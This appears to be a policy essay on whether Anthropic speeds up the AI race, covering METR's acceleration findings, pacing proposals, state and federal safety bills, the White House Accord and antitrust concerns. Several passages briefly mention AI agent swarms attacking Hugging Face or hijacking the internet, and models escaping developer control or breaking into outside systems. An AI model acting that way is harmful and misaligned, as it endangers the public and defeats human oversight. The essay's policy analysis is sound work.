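In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether people should follow his advice depends on who would replace them. Anthropic would slow down if it lost researchers it couldn't easily replace, but if it hired equally good people who worried less about safety, it would work at the same speed with fewer internal critics. A coordinated departure would be more likely to slow it than a few separate resignations.

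The largest protest came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signers at first, and the number soon passed 1,000.

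*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics among the statement's signatories. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Verdon is very unlikely to have signed because he thinks Anthropic is moving too fast. The statement also accuses the company of trying to amass power, and people who want open or faster development can agree with that accusation. The many signatures are therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement that it has sped up the race.

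The organisers' own case, in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, is that Anthropic has pushed recursive self-improvement harder than any other company by concentrating on models that write code. The newsletter quotes Anthropic's claim to investors that faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

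The newsletter also says that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund so many of them. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares could strengthen this influence. If critics do hold back, people outside the field may hear too little about the harm Anthropic does. That would help explain Anthropic's good reputation, but it wouldn't show whether the reputation is wrong.

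### What METR found inside Anthropic

The claim that Anthropic itself is moving faster has much better support. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was helping the company build AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

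METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of it to AI, which was mainly helping human researchers rather than working alone. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's overall speed rose much less, which suggests that they overestimated the effect or that other parts of the work still take as long as before.

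The acceleration is easy to miss from outside. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if you look only at released models, you can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to argue. He also gives METR's wider range for the speedup, about 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster.

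Both reasons may be sincere, since secrecy can both protect Anthropic's lead and slow its rivals. In Gan's model, if every lab published everything it learned about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But if Anthropic published its methods while the others kept theirs secret, it would probably just help them catch up.

Anthropic's speed also matters for its own promises, because its safety policy applies special rules to a model once AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In a revised prospectus, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*, the company said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of that acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading her colleagues' report that it already had. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic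 had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

None of this shows that Anthropic is the fastest lab. METR hasn't published a comparable investigation of the others, and OpenAI has its own plan to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the other labs' speed is a response to Anthropic.

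### Would others have built it anyway?

Anthropic's main defence is that staying out wouldn't have stopped others from building AI. Amodei argues that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also hopes that a careful company with a successful business can influence the others, which would be hard to do from outside the market.

The first part of this defence is partly convincing. OpenAI and Google were already building large language models in 2021, and companies such as DeepSeek later showed that newcomers could come close to the frontier. But although powerful AI would have arrived without Anthropic, it might have arrived later. If Anthropic brought it forward by six months, the world lost six months of preparation time.

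To show that Anthropic made things worse, critics need to establish that AI would have advanced more slowly without it, and that the lost time mattered more than any safety improvements Anthropic brought. They can point to ChatGPT's launch and to general evidence that labs respond to each other's products. But they also need to say what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. Several of them had helped build GPT-3, and Amodei had led research at OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have advanced faster and had less competition. Much of the money investors gave Anthropic could also have gone to OpenAI or xAI.

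Anthropic's defenders need to show that its influence on safety outweighs any acceleration of the race. They can point to safety frameworks, embedded evaluators and published research, although governments and METR also deserve some credit for spreading them. The defenders also need to explain why Anthropic had to build frontier models to get these results. METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models without building any of its own, but it could do so only because Anthropic gave it access. No frontier lab gave outsiders this kind of access in 2021.

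In Gan's main example, finishing a month earlier adds about 0.083 to a total danger of 1.39, an increase of 6%. The proportion is almost the same when the chance of catastrophe is only 25%. So, as a rough estimate, Anthropic's safety work would have to make the whole industry about 6% safer to offset each month by which the company speeds up the final race. Offsetting three months would require reducing the danger by roughly a sixth. Nobody knows how much Anthropic speeds up the race or how much safer it makes the industry, but by this calculation a modest acceleration could cancel out the benefit of a useful safety technique.

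The harm from any acceleration also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, Anthropic did little harm by speeding up AI development in its early years. But each month matters much more now, and METR found that Anthropic's own progress has roughly doubled in speed in the past year.

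People who worry about AI still disagree over whether to persuade labs to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in front, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. Anthropic favours being in front. After a White House meeting on AI in September, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin listed this comment among Anthropic's worrying decisions, and thezvi repeated it.

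A lead would help most if it were large and Anthropic used it to slow down. A narrow lead may be worse than none, since Dafoe's account implies that labs feel the most pressure when they are almost level. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so any lead Anthropic had in released models was small.

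### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

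Under Amodei's proposal, which he called pacing, labs would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Limiting the speed of progress would require coordination between companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic volunteered to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but not yet to slow down. Gan's results help explain why. A lab that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost and gets only about a quarter of the benefit that a common rule would bring.

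Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman quickly agreed with the call for a slowdown and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk's company competes with Anthropic but also rents it data centre capacity, so he earns money from its growth. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Google DeepMind also supported the call.

Altman explained two days later that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*, Altman accepted that safety measures carry significant costs and said that competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the run will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.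 Altman said labs could begin such work without waiting for new laws, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026).

A lab gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that would also bind its competitors. In Gan's model, all the labs would be better off under a common rule, so even selfish ones should support it. But once everyone had slowed down, each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again. The executives' support therefore doesn't guarantee that their companies would stick to a voluntary limit.

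The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. A slowdown could help whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies slow down without giving up commercial advantage. But Anthropic might have gained more by continuing to accelerate, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal.

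President Trump was open to some guardrails but rejected the case for slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs use to train AI, also disagreed with Amodei. Trump was talking about a race with one enormous prize, and the labs Gan describes are least willing to wait in that kind of race. Governments that believe this may push labs to hurry even when the labs' leaders would prefer more time.

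### Has any lab slowed down?

Since the summer, OpenAI has twice paused training, and Anthropic has postponed its next large training run from November to January. These delays to particular projects don't necessarily mean that either company is developing AI more slowly than it was a year ago.

METR's investigation of Anthropic ended too early to cover the postponement. If the company made no progress for six weeks and then returned to 1.9 times its old speed, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before over a full year. In practice it would lose less, because researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing for the next run. The delay could still make that run considerably safer if Anthropic uses the time well.

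So far, the best outside measurement of a lab's progress shows acceleration. Altman's definition of pacing is also hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without its precautions. Even a company that doubled its speed could truthfully say that it might have tripled it without precautions.

OpenAI has suggested a more concrete test. In November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published the perplexity of its models after pretraining and asked other labs to do the same so that everyone could monitor the pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If labs agreed on how to measure it, outsiders could see whether it was falling more slowly than before. But a lab could meet a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much more capable through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

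## Can a safety-focused lab help bring in rules that bind everyone?

No lab has to publish its perplexity or respect a limit that a rival suggests. A law could compel all of them, and it would also stop competitors from using a cautious lab's delay to overtake it. In Gan's main example, a lab that almost stops working on capabilities achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. By that estimate, the lab could do as much good, and stay in business, by raising the chance of such a rule by 27 percentage points. Anthropic's lobbying may therefore matter more than its delays.

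### What a law would have to cover

If a law makes every lab test new models for a month, rivals can't use that month to win a careful lab's customers. If a law makes labs pay for more of the harm they cause, skipping the tests becomes more expensive. A compulsory wait between one model and the next would leave labs with less to gain from rushing their other precautions.

Disclosure does less by itself, because a lab that only has to publish its test results can test for two days and say so.

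The table compares three state bills with the federal bill that Anthropic drafted. None of them limits how fast labs may advance.

| Bill | Outside checks | Disclosure | Power to stop a model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Annual audits | Safety plans and audit reports | Courts, after harm or if a threat is imminent | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | None | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents within 15 days | None | Became law in September 2025 |
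| RAISE Act, New York | None in the final version | Safety frameworks, incidents within 72 hours | Dropped before signing | Became law in December 2025 |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Safety plans, model reports, serious incidents | A federal judge, if catastrophe is imminent | Anthropic is revising it |

### Anthropic and the state laws

SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. An early version would also have let the state penalise a developer for poor precautions before anyone was hurt. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow that power and rely mainly on liability for actual disasters. Wiener accepted several of the changes it proposed.

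The change weakened the bill where it mattered most, because the threat of damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't fully endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

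Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. It left out the duty of care, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company preferred federal rules but said AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which Anthropic had pioneered. Amodei had explained why this needed a law in a *New York Times* article that June. He thought companies might lose their incentive to disclose such details as their models became more powerful, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported.

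But each lab still writes its own framework, so the law gives it a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the top fine to $3 million and brought the act close to SB 53, and Anthropic welcomed the result.

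In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei lists both laws and a third in Illinois among those Anthropic helped to pass. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so strict rules might have missed them. Disclosure rules would come first and provide the evidence for better laws. The argument is reasonable, but it also led Anthropic to support laws that mostly required what it already did.

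Anthropic took a bigger political risk by opposing a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws a few months earlier. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1 in July 2025.

### The leaked federal bill

By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block unsafe ones. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

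The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. It also overrode state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would have removed much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

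Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill would protect people less than existing law does. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), he objected that a judge deciding whether to stop a model would have to consider the harm to its developer, but not the possible harm to the public from leaving it running. The attack on Hugging Face did only slight damage, so the government could have used the bill to stop OpenAI's agents only by proving that something far worse was about to happen.

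Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical of the bill. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his view that it was "pretty reasonable" and gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. But it gave officials much less power to write new rules or shut models down in an emergency. Bullock also noted that the government wouldn't license the auditors. They would then compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audits, creating another race to the bottom.

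Anthropic's own proposals from June were stronger on this point. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company wanted a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs couldn't choose the most lenient ones. Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this condition because it was weaker than some state laws on matters such as labs' internal use of models.

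Anthropic had a reason besides profit to limit officials' powers. The Trump administration had blacklisted it in February and restricted access to its best models in June. Bullock thought someone who takes safety seriously might still want to deny such a government emergency powers it could abuse. The risk of abuse would justify a strict role for judges, but it doesn't explain why the labs should choose unlicensed auditors.

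Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied on October 18. thezvi reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to give states a larger role and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California law. He pointed out that the draft let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally and required labs to report when a model broke into outside systems. He also defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking models, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

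In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's bill as an early draft competing with several others. One comes from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. A safety-focused lab with influence in Congress can evidently delay a law as well as promote one.

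### What other companies want and spend

Anthropic's rivals have mostly resisted state laws and asked for national ones. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with European or federal standards in place of compliance with its own. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that companies told Congress they wanted a single guideline for transparency. A national rule could be stricter than California's, but overriding state laws before Congress passes one would leave no rule in place.

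OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. In June 2026, it proposed that a stronger federal institute evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan reads like a list of obligations but depends on steps that OpenAI doesn't mention. Semafor reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, later urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

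The companies and their leaders also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million that favours lighter regulation. Its first target was Bores, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into politics but later withdrew $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes.

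Anthropic's $20 million was at most a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. A safety-focused lab that tries to change the law should expect richer opponents, though money doesn't decide every election.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei proposed much stronger legislation than his company's lobbyists had circulated six weeks earlier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

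- Labs would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or outsiders it approves, would test and audit models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Labs would give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
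- After a large gain in capability, a lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. Officials could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a set level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials could halt it.

The fourth principle is the only one that directly limits speed. Suppose a lab needs four months to build each model with the previous one's help. A 90-day wait would stretch that to seven months if all work stopped during the wait. The real delay would be shorter, because the lab could keep working with older models.

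Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts the first three principles would have much force. He can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that a lab such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. The power to halt a model might solve this if officials had the expertise and independence to use it.

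### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and put an independent committee of the board in charge.

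These layers could catch careless mistakes, and a board committee that receives bad news in writing will find it harder to ignore. But the accord has no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The accord also doesn't limit speed, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

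The accord does little to reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A lab that finds a serious fault must still decide whether to delay while its rivals continue. However, the signatories said that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

American antitrust law may prevent labs from slowing down together, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If three labs agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would have to wait, and each lab could keep charging for its old model without worrying that one of the others would release a better one. Oil companies that agreed to pump less would harm their customers in a similar way.

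Such an agreement may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents judges from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

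Labs can still cooperate in many ways under antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the authorities approved in 2014. Labs may also test models jointly, and any lab can slow down on its own. They run an antitrust risk when they discuss release dates, training spending or the pace of development with rivals.

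In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had gone further and sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could already talk about safety without a waiver.

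The rules Amodei wants don't seem to require an antitrust exemption. If Congress orders every lab to wait 90 days, labs that obey haven't conspired with each other. Antitrust law also lets competitors lobby together for such a rule. Labs would need an exemption only to slow down together before Congress acts, and an exemption for that purpose would be the most open to abuse.

Most of the Chamber's experts preferred official guidance to an exemption. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them when aicentral examined the problem in *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. A favorable answer wouldn't stop a state or a private company from suing, so cautious lawyers might still advise against a joint slowdown.

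### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic would profit from a law that slowed AI development. Frontier labs spend huge sums on training to keep rivals from getting ahead. Under such a law, each lab could spend less without falling behind, and new companies would struggle to pay for audits that Anthropic could easily afford.

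The article compares Amodei's plan to the published prices that American railways once lobbied for, which stopped any railway from secretly undercutting the others. Inspectors enforcing a safety agreement among labs would also enforce a cartel.

Companies that release open-weight models can't recall the copies, so they couldn't fully obey an order to suspend a model. A rule allowing such orders would favour Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own computers, even if the rule were written purely for safety.

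Anthropic's defenders can reply that its June proposals leave most companies out. They apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. The thresholds would protect most startups, but a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks also thought the leaked bill's definition of a frontier model was broad enough to hurt startups.

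In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, says Anthropic's proposals are too weak. He agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but argues that an industry will never demand harsh penalties for itself. Bank examiners have influence because the government can punish banks. Without such penalties, he thinks, outside evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He would make labs liable when their products hack websites and fine them heavily enough that they slow down to protect themselves.

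Karpf's argument fits the leaked bill well, since the bill let labs choose and pay their own auditors and made it hard to block a model. It fits Amodei's November principles less well, because they would give officials a powerful penalty, the ability to halt training, and would still allow lawsuits. But Amodei set out those principles in an essay, which doesn't bind Anthropic's lobbyists.

A company's motives are easier to judge from its private requests than from its public statements. In the one comparison the leak allowed, the private text was weaker than the public promise. Records of Anthropic's meetings on SB 1047 and the Senate bill would show whether it often asks for less in private than it says it wants in public.

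It would also help to know which companies a rule would hurt most. If a rule hurts Anthropic more than it hurts rivals, self-interest is a poor explanation for Anthropic's support. The 60-to-90-day wait might be such a rule, because Anthropic depends heavily on its own models for research and a lab behind the frontier could catch up during the wait. Anthropic's support for a requirement to publish documents it already publishes is much weaker evidence of a motive other than self-interest. Researchers could also check whether Anthropic still supports the wait if it falls behind OpenAI or gains a larger lead.

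Share prices might show whether investors expect a rule to keep competitors out. The jump in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei published his principles fits the theory of capture. But in the same essay he announced the training delay and said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, a claim that made shares in several software companies fall. A better test would use news about a bill alone, such as an unexpected vote in Congress.
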